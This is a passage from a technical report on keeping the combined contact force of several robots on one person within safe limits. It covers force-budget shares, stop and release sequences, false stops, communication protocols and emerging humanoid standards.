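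B must confirm that its measured force has fallen, not just that it has received the command. At the 25 N/mm stiffness used in DGUV's chest test, B must retreat 0.6 mm to reduce its force by 15 N, which takes 60 ms at 10 mm/s. If the command to B, the confirmation and the message to A take 20 ms each, A waits a total of 120 ms for its extra force.

Each share above the fixed level should also expire unless the controller renews it. If A loses its link, its own clock ends the 75 N share and A returns to 60 N without needing a message. The fixed shares add up to the budget, so if the whole network fails, every robot eventually ends up at a safe level.

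The same rule is dangerous for a robot whose current share is below its fixed one. If B loses its link while holding 45 N and immediately returns to its fixed share of 60 N, A may still hold 75 N. B has to stay at 45 N until A's extra share is certain to have ended. Once the controller loses contact with B, it must stop renewing A's extra share.

B must wait for at least the sum of the delays, plus an allowance for differences between the clocks. For example, if the controller detects the lost link within 100 ms, A's last renewal lasts 500 ms, and A then needs 60 ms to back off, the delays add up to 660 ms.

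A link can also fail in one direction. If B's messages still reach the controller but the controller's messages no longer reach B, the controller may keep renewing A's 75 N while B's waiting time runs out. Each message from B should therefore include the number of the last controller message B received, so that the controller can treat B as lost when that number stops increasing.

With these rules, how long a share lasts affects useful work more than safety. If it lasts a long time, a disconnected robot waits longer before it may return to its fixed share, and a newly arrived robot waits longer before it may touch the person. If it is very short, a brief network fault reduces the force a robot may apply in the middle of a task. The calculation also assumes that A can back off when its share ends, which a jammed or unpowered robot cannot do.

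### Lippi and Marino's limit for a whole team

The nearest precedent for one limit across several robots concerns distance and speed, not contact force. In *A Control Barrier Function Approach to Human-multi-robot Safe Interaction*, Lippi and Marino (2021) calculate a single safety index for a person near a team of robots. They assume that the robots and the person share a workspace but must not touch.

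For one point on a robot moving at 0.1 m/s or more and one point on the person, the index in their simulation is

f = d + tanh(ḋ)

where d is the distance between the points in metres and ḋ is the rate at which it changes, in metres per second. The function tanh keeps the contribution of speed between −1 and 1. A higher value means more safety, so the index rises when the robot is farther away or moving away. For slower points, the formula gradually reduces the effect of speed.

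Lippi and Marino average f along each link of a robot, add up the links and average the result over points on the person's body. They then add up the robots and require the total to stay above a minimum:

F = F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N ≥ F_min

If the planned motion would break this constraint, an optimiser slows the team down by making the smallest change that satisfies both the constraint and the joint limits. The robots stay on their planned path, at any speed from zero to full speed, so they can keep carrying a shared load.

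The simulation had three industrial arms on mobile bases carrying loads from two pick-up stations to a drop-off point while a person walked through the area. The index fell to the minimum of 33 twice, for about five seconds and then for about three, and the robots slowed down both times. A related journal article, *Human Multi-Robot Safe Interaction* (2021), describes centralised and distributed versions of the approach and includes experiments on real industrial robots.

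The structure is close to what a force budget needs, with one quantity for the whole team, one limit, and the smallest correction that satisfies the limit. But the safety index grows with distance, so when the robots are not working in formation, those far away can raise the sum enough to hide one that is dangerously close.

The simulation's own settings can be used to test this. Suppose one robot's links average 0.5 m from the person and approach at 1 m/s. Each link contributes 0.5 − 0.76 = −0.26, so the eight links in the sum contribute about −2. If the other two robots are each 4 m away and keep their distance, they contribute 32 each. F is then about 62, nearly twice the minimum, so the constraint would not slow the approaching robot. Even a robot already touching the person would contribute no less than −8, leaving F at 56 or more. The constraint fails to slow the robot at 0.5 m once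 the other two are about 2.2 m away. This calculation treats all the links of a robot as equally distant, but a more detailed model would not remove the effect.

Lippi and Marino dealt with part of this problem in an earlier paper, *Safety in human-multi robot collaborative scenarios* (2018). They calculated an upper bound on the index when one robot is exactly at the minimum permitted distance from the person, and set F_min to that bound. If the index is above F_min, every robot is farther away than the minimum. The bound exists only because they assume the robots are in formation, which limits how far the others can be from the person. If the robots move independently, there is no such bound, so no value of F_min can guarantee the minimum distance, and each robot would need its own constraint.

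A summed contact force does not have this weakness, because a distant robot adds zero to the total and cannot offset the force of a near one. A designer could therefore keep the structure of Lippi and Marino's controller and replace its constraint with S ≤ B. Their simulation is evidence that an optimiser can slow a team of robots to respect a shared limit, but not that it could control the force on a person's chest, which can change much faster than the distance to a robot across the room.

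### How one robot keeps to its share

Whatever design assigns the shares, each robot has to enforce its own. One method is a control barrier function, which restricts motion more and more as the robot approaches a limit. Let h be the force still available, the share minus the measured force F. The controller permits only motions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant that sets how quickly the robot may use up what remains. Pressing into tissue of stiffness k at speed v raises the force at a rate of kv, so the rule becomes a speed limit:

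v ≤ α(share − F) / k

With a 75 N share, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and α set to 5 per second, robot A may press in at up to 15 mm/s when it first touches the chest, at up to 2 mm/s when the force reaches 65 N, and not at all at 75 N. If the controller cuts the share to 60 N while the force is 75 N, A must initially retreat at 3 mm/s or more. At the slowest permitted retreat, the force takes about half a second to fall by 14 of the 15 N excess. Reducing the force within the 60 ms assumed for time-limited shares would require a much larger α or a separate command to back off quickly.

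Dawson, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control*, tested a controller of this type on a TIAGo, a mobile robot with two arms. The user specifies the largest permitted force in each direction, and the controller does not require the stiffness of whatever the robot touches. The controller ran 30 times a second. With the limit at 25 N, the arm held its position under a hanging load of 20 N. When they added another 5 N, the arm moved down.

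The movement did not immediately reduce the force, because the load was still hanging from the arm. The mathematical guarantee assumes that contact behaves like a spring, so that backing away lowers the force. With several robots, this assumption can fail on a person too. If B pushes the person towards A, the force between A and the person may stay the same as A retreats, because the person follows. A can then stay within its share of the limit only if B pushes less or A moves away faster than the person.

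A robot's share also limits the overall size of its force, whereas Dawson and colleagues limit the force separately in each of three perpendicular directions. Three limits of 75 N would allow a diagonal push of 130 N. To keep the force within a 75 N share in every direction, each limit would have to be 43 N.

Barrier functions can also enforce other contact rules. Ferraguti, Bertuletti and colleagues use them in *A control barrier function approach for maximizing performance* to let one robot work as productively as possible while satisfying ISO/TS 15066. But a controller can limit contact force only as accurately as it can measure or estimate that force. *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (2026) assumes that the robot can measure the person's force on its hand, for example with a wrist sensor, which would miss contact at the robot's elbow.

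Another approach is to cap the force that the controller commands, as Cao and Tang did on a UR5e industrial arm. Their controller normally brings the arm back to its intended position under a steady load, which it estimates without a force sensor. A wrist sensor recorded the contact force only for comparison.

In one test with the cap set to 20 N, a person pushed on the tool with slowly increasing force. The commanded force reached 20 N when the person was pushing with 16 N, and stayed there as the push rose to 20 to 25 N and held. The tool moved 5.4 mm and stopped, because joint friction resisted the force above the cap. The commanded force was therefore 4 N higher than the contact force at one point and up to 5 N lower at another.

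In another run, with a cap of 17 N and a hanging mass of about 1.5 kg, the commanded force was at the cap for 82% of the time under load and never exceeded it. A controller that keeps driving the robot back to its position will use all the force available up to the cap, so a person standing in the way could feel that robot's full share of the force budget for as long as they stay there. Several such robots could all be at their limits at once, and a designer should not treat that as rare.

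The total contact force can therefore exceed a limit placed on commanded force. If four robots each commanded their cap of 25 N and friction in each arm added 5 N, the person would bear 120 N instead of 100 N. The extra 20 N would use up half of the 40 N allowance for errors before counting any sensor error. The 5 N figure comes from one arm in one posture, and stiff gearboxes or locked brakes could add much more.

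Friction also matters when a robot has to give up force. If the controller lowers B's cap from 60 N to 45 N, friction may hold the arm in place, and the force on the chest may barely change. B has to move back until the force measured at the contact falls to 45 N, and A's share should not rise before then.

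## Stopping and releasing the person when the limit is reached

Even when every robot has a share of the limit, the total force can reach it, for example because the person leans into one of the robots or an extra robot arrives. The system then has to stop the force from rising and remove it. Stopping every robot at once may keep the person trapped, and releasing the person from the robots in the wrong order may make the person fall.

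### Stopping, cutting the power and backing away

An emergency stop starts when someone presses a button. A protective stop starts when a safety device, such as a light curtain, detects something. What the motors do next is a separate choice, and DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015) lists three categories:

- In category 0, the motors lose power immediately and the brakes halt the joints.
- In category 1, the motors slow the robot down and lose power once it stands still.
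- In category 2, the motors slow the robot down and keep their power, while the controller monitors that the robot stays in place.

None of these moves the robot away from the person. That takes active release, in which the robot drives itself away from the contact.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the default reliability levels in ISO 10218-2:2025 as PL d for a protective stop and PL c for an emergency stop, on a scale from PL a to PL e. An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger and reaching the button, whereas a total-force limit acts automatically, so a designer should treat the limit as a protective stop and aim for at least PL d.

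There is less guidance on actively releasing the person. According to the abstract in ANSI's *Safety of machinery*, the emergency stop standard ISO 13850 does not cover reversing a machine's motion, although a reversal can be part of an emergency stop. The standard also exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

The type of stop affects both the peak force and whether the arm moves away afterwards. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) measured 2,250 collisions between three robot arms and a force-measuring device. When the device was fixed in place, a UR10e arm whose pressure-sensitive skin triggered the emergency stop hit it with 56% less peak force, on average, than the bare arm. A milder stop reduced the peak by only 10%. But the emergency stop locked the arm against the device, whereas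 the arm otherwise generally bounced back.

The UR10e's clamping force stayed below 140 N. A KUKA iiwa arm remained at the point of contact, and its clamping force exceeded 140 N even with a padded skin. The measuring device imitated the back of a hand, so these forces don't apply to the chest, although the trade-off between a low peak force and a quick release probably does.

Making the robot go limp may not free the person either. Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues (2023) clamped an object in one leg of a robot whose three jointed legs carry a single platform (*Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration*). The object stayed clamped when the motors stopped driving the robot, which they attribute to effects such as magnetic resistance in the motors. Every form of active release they tried ended the contact within 110 ms, and the fastest was backing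 the robot away along the direction of the estimated force.

Their software distinguished clamping from an ordinary collision in only 80% of cases, but the robot's backing away did not depend on that distinction. *SafePR* (2025) describes ways to release a person from different types of contact while keeping the robot from colliding with itself. Several robots around one person would also have to avoid each other.

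### Which robots stop together

Factory cells often link safety devices to robots with simple switched circuits. Each industrial robot has an input for protective stops, separate from its emergency stop input, to which the installer connects door switches and light curtains. The skin that Svarny and colleagues used works the same way. Its pads form a chain of closed switches, duplicated in two channels, and any pad that detects contact opens the chain and stops the robot. A pad also opens the chain if it loses its internal air pressure, so damage to the skin stops the robot instead of leaving an undetected gap.

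A cross-robot interlock could use the same wiring. Robot A would open a circuit connected to robot B's protective stop input whenever A reached its limit, and B would stop without force data from A. But the circuit has only two states, so it cannot show whether A is pressing, lifting or broken. If those events call for different responses, the robots need several circuits or safety-rated messages, which are harder to arrange between robots of different makes.

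The table gives one proposed set of responses, not a summary of existing practice. The trip level is the force reading at which the system acts.

| Event in robot A | Robots pressing on the person | Robots supporting the person | Robots nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the trip level while pressing | Back off together with A | Hold | Stop approaching |
| Fails while pressing | Back off | Hold | Stop, and treat A as a fixed obstacle |
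| Fails while lifting | Back off | Hold | Stop and keep clear |
| Someone presses its emergency stop | Stop, then back off on a separate command | Hold | Stop |

The last row separates stopping from backing off because whoever pressed the button may have seen a robot backing in a dangerous direction.

According to DGUV, an emergency stop should normally halt the hazardous movements of the whole installation. The designer may divide a very large installation into sections, which must be recognisable from the layout and marked by signs at the buttons. If a neighbouring section would remain dangerous, the stop must act there too. For deciding what each button should stop, the trade magazine Control Design recommends considering what the operator can see from the button, how a stop would affect the safety of the process, and any adjacent hazards.

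Those rules assume that the machines stay in one place. Mobile robots in a home have no fixed sections, so the stop button on any robot that could touch a person should stop every robot that could touch that person. Otherwise, a carer might push the button on the nearest robot while another kept pressing on the patient's chest.

### How delay turns into force

A robot keeps pressing harder until the stop takes effect. Since the force rises at the tissue's stiffness k times the closing speed v, a delay t adds

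ΔF = k × v × t

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the ISO/TS 15066 value for the chest's stiffness as 25 N/mm. At a compression speed of 10 mm/s, a delay of 0.4 s therefore compresses the chest by another 4 mm and adds 100 N.

If two robots press on the chest from opposite sides, each moving at 10 mm/s, they compress it at 20 mm/s and the squeeze force rises by 200 N. The summed force rises by 400 N because it includes both contacts. In the four-robot case, with the person on the floor, each robot could add 100 N if the tissue under each pad behaved like a separate spring.

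A single stiffness is a simplification. DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) gives each body location two slopes, one for light compression and one for heavier compression. A designer should use the steeper slope because the force may already be high when the stop begins.

A limited literature search found no study that measured how long one robot takes to stop after a contact on another. The closest figure comes from Zahir and colleagues, who fitted their textile sensor to a Franka arm and measured about 403 ms from detection to the robot's reaction. They did not divide that figure into stages. The next table combines figures from separate sources into a similar total for one robot pressing at 10 mm/s.

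| Stage | Delay | Basis | Added force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 50 ms | Lag of the force estimate, from the filter setting of Mohammad and colleagues | 12.5 N |
| Network | 20 ms | Assumed | 5 N |
| Decision | 1 ms | Control cycle of Mohammad and colleagues | 0.3 N |
| Braking | 300 ms | A stopping-time setting of the UR10e, reported by Svarny and colleagues | 75 N |
| Total | 371 ms | | 93 N |

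None of these four figures was measured directly on a linked system. The braking figure is also too high, because the robot slows down as it brakes. If its speed fell steadily to zero, braking would add 37.5 N and the total would be 55 N. At 10 mm/s, the robot might stop much sooner than its setting allows.

Installers therefore have to measure the delay on the real robots. DGUV notes that load, speed and arm extension all affect braking, and that a category 0 stop also depends on brake temperature, wear and dirt. A trip level that was safe at installation could become too high as the brakes wear.

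The trip level has to leave room for both sensor error and delay:

trip level = limit − sensor error − kvt

With a squeeze limit of 140 N and an error of 10 N, this gives the following values for the chest.

| Closing speed | Trip level, 0.1 s delay | Trip level, 0.4 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/s | 125 N | 110 N |
| 5 mm/s | 117 N | 80 N |
| 10 mm/s | 105 N | 30 N |
| 20 mm/s (two robots at 10 mm/s each) | 80 N | None |

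In the last case, the force would exceed 140 N even if the system reacted to the first touch, so the robots have to approach more slowly or stop faster.

A fixed trip level of 30 N would also interrupt useful work, such as holding a dressing in place with 45 N. The system could instead raise the trip level as the robots slow down, so that they approach gently and press harder once they are nearly still. This works only if a safety-rated function keeps the speed low during contact. DGUV warns that if the drive electronics fail just as a stop begins, the robot may accelerate. The industrial "reduced speed" of up to 250 mm/s is far too fast, because at that speed the force on a clamped chest would rise from zero to 140 N in 22 ms.

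### When stopping is the wrong response

If the four robots pressing on someone's chest stop and hold their positions, the load remains 520 N, however quickly they stopped.

Cutting the power is more dangerous with a humanoid than with an arm bolted to a table. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) notes that a humanoid with its joints braked and its power off is not necessarily safe, because it can fall over. The average model in the survey weighs 66 kg. If one rested entirely on a person, the load would be about 647 N, more than the four robots apply.

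Prather and Keller also note that most safety standards do not allow a stop to create new hazards. A humanoid may need to take a step or shift its arms before it can stand still, and those movements can endanger someone nearby. It would therefore need a planned way to stop from each posture in which it touches a person.

When several robots are lifting a person, it is dangerous for one to let go because the others have to take over its load. Suppose four supports each carry 172 N, an equal share of a 70 kg person's weight. If one lets go and the other three share the load equally, each carries 229 N, which exceeds DGUV's sustained limit of 210 N for the back and shoulders. The load would probably not divide evenly, and the person might slide off before the robots could adjust.

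A pressing robot should release the person when something goes wrong, but a lifting robot should hold on. Since one robot may do both jobs within a few minutes, the system must continuously track which one the robot is doing, and this tracking must be as reliable as the stop itself.

### Releasing two robots that press

Suppose robots A and B press on a standing person's chest and back with 100 N each. If the chest has a stiffness of 25 N/mm, they compress it by 4 mm in total. If A withdraws while B's controller keeps its force at 100 N, B follows the person and may push them over. That force would accelerate a 70 kg person at 1.4 m/s² if nothing resisted it.

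A safer order is:

1. Both robots stop regulating their force and hold their positions, so that neither follows the person.
2. Both retreat at the same speed. At 10 mm/s each, the squeeze disappears after 0.2 s.
3. Both continue until the person has room to move, then stop and wait for a new command.

If A has jammed, B alone can end the squeeze by retreating 4 mm, which takes 0.4 s at the same speed. B must then keep retreating so that the person can get out from between the two robots.

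The order of retreat matters less when both robots press from above on someone lying on the floor. Each retreat reduces the load on the chest, so both should retreat at once. If their arms cross, the robot whose arm is on top has to move first. If one robot presses on a seated person while another supports their back, the pressing robot should retreat first and the other should stay in place until the person is stable.

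### Releasing two robots that lift

Now suppose A and B hold a 70 kg person above a bed, each with two supports under the body. If A detects a fault and releases, B has to carry all 687 N from one end, and the person will probably fall. The order should be:

1. Both robots stop and hold.
2. The controller checks that the bed is still underneath and that no arm or leg is in the way.
3. Both robots lower the person at the same speed until load cells in the bed show the full weight.
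4. Each robot confirms that it carries almost nothing, then withdraws its supports.

If A's motors have failed, lowering B alone would tip the person. B should hold while someone raises the bed or brings a hoist, and the brakes on both robots must be able to hold the load without power until then. If the robots exceed the squeeze limit during the lift, they should lower the person promptly instead of letting go.

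Delay matters less here than when robots are pressing on a person. If A stops and B continues downward at 50 mm/s for 0.4 s, B ends up 20 mm lower, which tilts the person by about 1° if the supports are a metre apart. The system can therefore take a few tenths of a second to check before it acts, a delay that would be too long if two robots were closing on a chest.

This sequence is a proposal and would need tests with a dummy before anyone tried it on a person.

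### False stops

A safety system that stops too often gives people a reason to disable it, and DGUV lists bypassed safeguards among the causes of robot accidents. None of the sources here gives a rate of false stops that users will tolerate. That rate probably depends on the task, since a halt is a nuisance when a robot is fetching a towel but may be frightening when it is holding someone's leg.

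Linking robots so that a stop by one halts them all makes false stops more frequent. If each of four linked robots causes one false stop per 100 hours of contact, the group stops about every 25 hours, or roughly once a week at four hours of contact a day.

Frequent measurements can produce far more false stops than this. A controller that reads the total force 100 times a second takes a million readings in under three hours, so one false alarm per million readings would stop the robots several times a day. If the controller acted only after two high readings in a row, and the errors were independent, false stops would almost disappear. Waiting for the second reading would take another 10 ms, in which the force would rise by only 2.5 N at 10 mm/s. Waiting would not help if a sensor's zero point had drifted.

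When the total approaches the trip level, the controller can first slow the robots and forbid any increase in force, then make them back off only if the total keeps rising. It should log every stop with its cause, so that the owner can repair a faulty sensor instead of turning off the interlock. False stops matter even when nobody is touching the robot, because repeated category 0 stops wear the brakes.

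A carer robot that halts mid-task can create a new danger by leaving someone half turned onto their side, sitting unsupported on the edge of a bed or undressed in a cold room. Each task therefore needs planned resting positions, such as flat on the back or fully on one side with a support behind, and the robot should continue to the nearest one if it safely can. The normal stop in ISO 10218-2:2025 is a partial precedent. IBF Solutions describes it as a way to end work safely, for example without unintentionally dropping a load, and partly as a way to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

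Someone must also be able to end the halt. Under industrial rules, unlocking the emergency stop must not restart the robot; restarting it takes a separate start command. A person at home may be alone and unable to reach the controls, so they need a release they can operate from where they are held. A rescuer needs a way to move the robot by hand. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2024), the final draft of the standard for robot applications, includes clauses on preventing trapping and on moving robots without drive power.

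### Letting only one robot touch at a time

A much simpler interlock lets only one robot touch the person at a time. It must reliably detect when a robot is touching or about to touch someone, but it doesn't need to measure force. The pressure-sensitive skin in Svarny and colleagues' tests detected contact at about 2 N at the point of impact and at up to 8 N nearby, which would be sensitive enough for a switch.

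The first robot must withdraw and confirm that it is clear before another receives permission to make contact. If the permission signal fails, no robot may start a new contact. Because only one robot touches the person at a time, the total force is that robot's force, and its own limit applies. Two robots cannot close on the chest from opposite sides, so the 200 N rise in the earlier calculation cannot occur.

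The waiting robots must also stay far enough away to leave the person room to recoil. DGUV uses 1.6 m/s as the speed of a walking person or a reaching hand. At that speed, the person could come 0.64 m closer during a 0.4 s delay before a waiting robot reacted, so the robot should stay at least 0.64 m plus its stopping distance away.

The rule excludes some useful work. One robot could not steady a person while another held a dressing in place, and two could not share a lift. A robot also could not pass a person to another robot in mid-air, so it would have to set the person down on a bed or chair first. A designer could allow a two-robot lift as an exception if engineers had assessed the pair as a single machine.

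The rule also does not limit what one robot can do with two arms, or prevent it from pressing someone against the floor. If the permitted robot jams while holding a person, the rule keeps the other robots from helping, so a human rescuer must be able to free the person without them.

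## Applying one limit to robots from different manufacturers

Even the rule that only one robot may touch a person at a time depends on a permission signal that every robot obeys. A single manufacturer can define that signal for its own robots. When robots from different manufacturers share a room, the manufacturers have to agree on what each message means, how soon it must arrive and what a robot does if it never arrives. Existing protocols cover parts of this, and new standards for humanoids are being developed, but none of the protocols or standards discussed here is known to limit the total force on one person.

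### What the robots have to share

A shared safety controller needs to exchange four things with each robot:

- a stop signal, which also tells the robot whether to hold its position or back away
- the robot's share of the force budget and the time at which that share expires
- the force that the robot measures, with its largest likely error and the time of the reading
- the identity of the person whom the robot is touching

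The force reading needs the most careful definition. Suppose robot B reports 40 N with a largest error of 10 N, the reading is 20 ms old, and B presses no faster than 10 mm/s into a chest with a stiffness of 25 N/mm. The force could have risen by 5 N since the reading, so the controller should count 55 N. If B's manufacturer had supplied a typical error of 4 N instead of the largest error, the controller would count 49 N and could not detect the substitution. The manufacturers also have to agree whether "force" means the force at the hand or the sum over the whole robot, including the elbows.

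The controller can identify a person by a temporary label instead of a name. But robots from different manufacturers may label the same person differently, and the controller would then treat one person as two. It would give each robot the force budget for a robot working alone, as in a split network, and the total force on the person could reach 280 N. Mistakenly treating two people as one would only make the limit stricter. The robots should therefore report the position of each contact in shared room coordinates, and the controller should merge any two labels that could refer to the same person.

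### What fleet protocols carry

VDA 5050 is a fleet protocol, a common format in which mobile robots and the software that directs them exchange orders and status. It comes from the German car industry association VDA and the machinery association VDMA. VDA (2026) released version 3.0 as open source in April. According to VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), the protocol is for robots that transport materials. It is not a safety standard, specifies no security measures and does not divide responsibility among manufacturers, integrators and operators.

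The protocol is designed for transport, and its state messages do not report contact force. A robot sends its state when something relevant changes, and otherwise at least every 30 seconds. The safety part of the message has one field for the type of emergency stop that is active and another for whether something has entered the robot's protective field or touched its bumper. Even if a force field were added, a 30-second-old reading would be useless, because a force rising at 250 N per second would increase by 7,500 N in that time. The protocol also has an open field for extra information, but the fleet software may use it only for display and debugging, so a manufacturer could not rely on the controller to act on a force reading placed there.

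Orders and state messages travel by "best effort" delivery, in which the sender does not learn whether they arrived. A robot that loses its connection continues to the last point the fleet software released. This rule makes sense for a robot moving pallets, but a robot that followed it while pressing on someone would continue its task after the controller could no longer stop it.

VDA 5050's closest equivalent to a force budget is its permission to enter restricted zones. A robot requests entry, and the fleet software grants, queues or rejects the request. A permission may have an expiry time, which the software can extend by sending a new expiry time. After revoking a permission, the software must treat it as still valid until the robot confirms the change. A force share needs almost the same procedure, because the controller must not give robot B's share to robot A before B has released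 it.

Two details would have to change:

- If a permission ends while the robot is inside the zone, the robot stops unless the zone's settings tell it to continue or leave. For a robot pressing on a chest, stopping is the wrong default because the load remains.
- When someone takes over a robot by hand, it may have to withdraw its zone requests while it is still inside the zone. The fleet software can go on tracking its position. A force controller would have to keep the share reserved, because the robot may still be pressing.

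Other fleet systems cover less of the problem. Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics Publishes Interoperability Standard for Autonomous Mobile Robots* describes a format with a setup message and a status message, and the status can include where the robot is going. Open-RMF, an open-source framework, links fleets from different manufacturers through software adapters and resolves conflicts between their planned routes. ISO's *Robotics — Industrial mobile robots — Communications and interoperability* (2026), published in October as ISO 21423, covers messages among industrial mobile robots, fleet managers and equipment such as lifts. Its 2025 draft excluded safety-related requirements.

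### How a safety protocol catches a bad message

Industrial safety devices use different protocols, among them PROFIsafe, CIP Safety and OPC UA Safety. These run over ordinary networks and assume that the network may lose, delay, repeat, reorder or corrupt any message. Engineers call such a network a black channel, because the safety case does not rely on anything inside it. The devices at the two ends do all the checking:

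- A running number or time stamp in each message reveals losses, repeats and messages out of order.
- A timer in the receiver runs out if no valid new message arrives in time.
- Sender and receiver codes reveal a message meant for another device.
- A checksum, which the sender calculates from the content, reveals changes on the way.

Suppose that every 20 ms the controller renews A's permission to press, and that A's timer is set to 100 ms. One lost message makes no difference, because the next arrives 20 ms later. If messages stop altogether, the timer runs out and A backs off. With A advancing at 10 mm/s, the force on the chest could rise by 25 N during those 100 ms, and the trip level has to allow for that increase.

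A randomly scrambled message has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing a 32-bit checksum. If the controller sent 100 messages a second and the network scrambled every one, a scrambled message would pass about every 1.4 years, but the timer would stop the robot long before then.

When the timer runs out, the receiver replaces the missing data with a safe value, which in factory equipment is usually zero. Zero is safe for a permission to move, but it would be dangerous for a force reading, because the controller would treat a robot that has stopped sending as one that is not touching anyone. The manufacturers could avoid this by sending the unused part of the share instead of the force. If B has a share of 45 N and presses with 40 N, it sends 5 N. If its messages stop, the controller reads zero and treats B as using all 45 N. This works only while B stays within its share, so B also needs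 a separate fault signal for when it exceeds that share.

These checks do not protect against an attacker. The method of calculating the checksum is public and uses no secret key, so someone with access to the network could send a false message with the right number, the right codes and a valid checksum. Detecting such a message requires cryptography in addition to the safety protocol.

A safety protocol also does not ensure that the data it carries is correct. It can deliver a reading of 40 N intact when the real force is 80 N. Devices that use PROFIsafe also need a gateway to communicate with those that use CIP Safety, because the protocols were developed for different industrial networks. OPC UA Safety is designed for controllers from different manufacturers and looks like the better starting point for a mixed group. Its publishers would still have to define what a "share" is, or leave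 that to a separate standard.

The table sets the four items against the two kinds of protocol.

| What the robots must share | Fleet protocols | Safety protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | VDA 5050 reports an emergency stop but is not a safety function | Their main use |
| Share and expiry time | VDA 5050 has timed permissions for zones, not forces | Can deliver the numbers, but manufacturers must define them |
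| Force, error and time | VDA 5050 time-stamps its messages, but its safety data contain no force | Can deliver the numbers, but manufacturers must define them |
| Person touched | No common label | No common label |

A workable design would send VDA 5050's timed permission over a safety protocol. This combination is a proposal, and a limited search found no test of it.

### Who answers for the combination

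Each manufacturer assesses its own robot. In a factory, a system integrator is then responsible for the installation. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021), a test procedure from a European research project, makes the integrator responsible for the risk assessment and for a manual that explains the remaining risks.

A home has no integrator, so if a family buys one robot to lift a man out of bed and a clinic lends him another to help with his dressings, nobody has assessed their combined effect on him, even though each manufacturer may have done everything required for its own product. Even the lifting robot alone is a problem, because Prather and Keller place helping an elderly person out of bed beyond the current standard for collaborative robots.

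Manufacturers assess intended use and foreseeable misuse, but the idea of what is foreseeable comes from factories. COVR notes that it typically excludes loss of consciousness and vandalism. In a care home, it is ordinary for someone to fall asleep under a robot's arm, and it may soon be ordinary to have a second make of robot in the same room. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and is expected to produce over 100,000 for the year. As these numbers grow, a manufacturer will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen another company's robot.

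Testing every combination of robots in advance is impractical. Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia “100 standard” da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry counted more than 400 humanoid models from Chinese companies in July. Four hundred models make 79,800 pairs, not counting groups of three or different software versions.

A care provider that supplies or approves every robot around its client is the most natural substitute for an integrator. It could refuse untested combinations of robots and keep a record of the tested ones. A family that buys its own robots has no such organisation to do this, and a seller who offers to link the robots may take on responsibility that none of the manufacturers wanted.

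### Four sets of rules now on the way

New rules will cover parts of this gap. The last column of the table concerns the case of several robots touching one person.

| Rule | State | Home use | Several robots touching one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft; publication aimed for about May 2028 | Excluded | Not mentioned in the public abstract |
| Revision of ISO 13482 | Final draft, in approval in September 2026 | Included, except medical uses | Not mentioned in the public abstract, which does cover physical contact |
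| China's six humanoid standards | In force from 1 April 2027 | Not settled by the public account | Not mentioned in the public account |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Included | General duties for machines that work as one assembly, but no total-force limit |

The first of these, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is for machines that need active control to stay upright, including humanoids. It applies only in workplaces closed to the public and covers only the robot itself. ISO has left the integration of applications to a later Part 2. A rule on the combined force of several robots would fit better in Part 2, but the rule still would not apply in homes.

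Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and allowed it 36 months, which she called fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. At the same pace, a project on total contact force approved in January 2027 would produce a standard in January 2030.

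ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which will replace the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, is more relevant to a home. It sets requirements for physical contact between people and service robots, for both personal and commercial use. But it excludes medical applications, so it might cover the lifting robot in the example and not the robot that helps with dressings. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a guide from Robot Magazine, the standard that applies to a humanoid also depends on how the buyer uses it, so the same machine can fall under different standards.

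China will have rules in force sooner. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with one of the drafters, describes five standards on technical requirements and one on simulated testing. The standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s when a humanoid approaches a person. They also require the robot to update its readings of its own body at least 200 times a second and to calculate each whole-body movement within 20 ms.

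The recommended speed limit cannot replace a force limit. If a robot kept moving at 0.5 m/s after reaching a chest that was against a wall, the force would pass 140 N after 5.6 mm of compression, or about 11 ms. That is less than the maximum time permitted for calculating a single movement. The common interfaces that the standards aim for would matter more to a group of robots from different manufacturers. The drafter, E Lei of the Beijing humanoid robot innovation centre, compares them to standard screw holes in cars, which spare suppliers from designing parts for each model.

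Further Chinese plans would help a controller tell robots apart. According to Itacanotizie.it, a draft programme that the ministry opened for comment in August would standardise unique identifiers for humanoids. Global Times describes the mandatory ethics standard proposed in December, which would make each identifier tamper-proof and define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers and operators. The standard would also require users to confirm intimate physical contact in advance. With two robots, the confirmation should cover both, because someone who agreed to be touched by one may not expect the other to touch them too.

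In Europe, the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. Like the directive, it treats several machines as one product if someone arranges and controls them to work as a whole towards the same end. A company that sells two robots with a common controller for lifting people would probably have to assess them together as one product, but this probably would not apply to two robots that happen to meet at a bedside. The Regulation sets general safety duties and leaves values such as contact forces to technical standards. Le Fil Robotique reports that none of the five ISO texts in Robot Magazine's guide, including ISO 25785-1 and the new ISO 13482, had been published when the magazine prepared it, so the duties may begin to apply before manufacturers have the standards that would show how to meet them.

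### Testing one contact, then several

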